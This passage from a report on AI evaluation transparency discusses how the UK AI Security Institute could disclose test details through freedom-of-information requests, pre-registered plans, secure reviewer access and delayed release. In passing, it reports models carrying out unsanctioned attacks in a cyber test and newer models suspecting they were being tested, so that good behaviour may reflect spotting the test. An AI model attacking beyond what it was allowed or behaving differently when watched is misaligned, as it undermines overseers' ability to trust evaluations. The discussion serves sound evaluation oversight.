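- Section 43 covers trade secrets and commercial interests.
- Section 22 covers information that the department already intends to publish, and section 22A covers some unfinished research.

Sections 23 and 41 are absolute exemptions. Under the others, the department has to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. A request for transcripts or private tasks would probably fail. A request for the number of runs or completed tests, or the date a developer received a draft, would have a better chance, because such facts are harder to describe as dangerous or commercially sensitive.

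A refusal can still be informative, because the department normally has to name the exemption and explain why it applies. AISI usually gives less explanation when it omits something from a report. In some cases, though, a department may decline to confirm that it holds the information at all. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can inspect the withheld material and decide whether the department was entitled to withhold it. The Commissioner does not decide whether the test was sound.

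### Registering the plan in advance

AISI already writes down its planned experiments and drafts much of the report before testing begins. If it published these plans, outsiders could see whether it had changed the measure of success after looking at the results. In the Astra case, a public plan could have fixed what counted as an attack and which scenarios would go into the headline figure. If AISI had dated each later change, the plan might also have explained the gap.

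A plan may contain hazardous details, but AISI could register it without publishing it. A standard function called SHA-256 turns any document into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. AISI could publish the fingerprint before the test and show the plan to a reviewer afterwards. The reviewer would recalculate the fingerprint, and a match would prove that nobody had altered the plan. Outsiders could not recover the plan from the fingerprint, as long as the plan contained enough text that they could not guess.

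A match would not show that the plan was good or that AISI had reported every test it ran. To rule out unreported tests, AISI would have to register every test and later report what happened to each one.

The main objection to registration is that testers learn as they go. AISI had good reason to improve the Astra simulation after seeing the early results, and a rigid plan would have left it with a worse test. But testers can add dated amendments to a registered plan. Registration would be most valuable for thresholds. In *Early lessons*, AISI wrote that it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would put a model above a dangerous level of capability. If it registered those definitions, neither AISI nor a developer could change the threshold after a model had crossed it.

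### Secure access, stated omissions and delayed release

Under secure access, vetted reviewers would read the tasks and transcripts on the institute's premises or computers. They wouldn't have to read everything. If a reviewer checked 50 randomly chosen runs of the Astra test and agreed with AISI's classification of every one, the reviewer could be 95% confident that AISI had misclassified fewer than about 6% of all the runs. Errors on that scale could move the 29.2% figure by up to about six points, which is not enough to lower it to the 12% in the system card. The public would have to trust the reviewer, so it would matter who chose the reviewer and whether AISI could edit the findings.

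The institute can state what it withheld and why with little downside. Doing so lets outsiders see which claims they have to take on trust, but it does not confirm that a result is correct. For example, AISI could have written that it was withholding the starting instructions for the other 85 scenarios to stop developers from training on them.

Delayed release would eventually let outsiders examine the actual test. According to Mathur, AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Once the new version is in use, AISI could remove anything still hazardous from the old one and release it. Other testers could then look for faults besides the router error that AISI found.

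However, the models that produced the original scores might be gone by then. A researcher could check whether the range worked as AISI described, but not whether GPT-6 Astra broke into it, unless the developer had kept an archived copy of the model and let reviewers use it.

Releasing a test can help later models recognise similar ones. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models carried out few or no unsanctioned attacks, but suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their behaviour was being tested. AISI could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. AISI would therefore have reason to share old scenarios from such tests only with vetted reviewers, because scenarios posted on the open internet could end up in training data.
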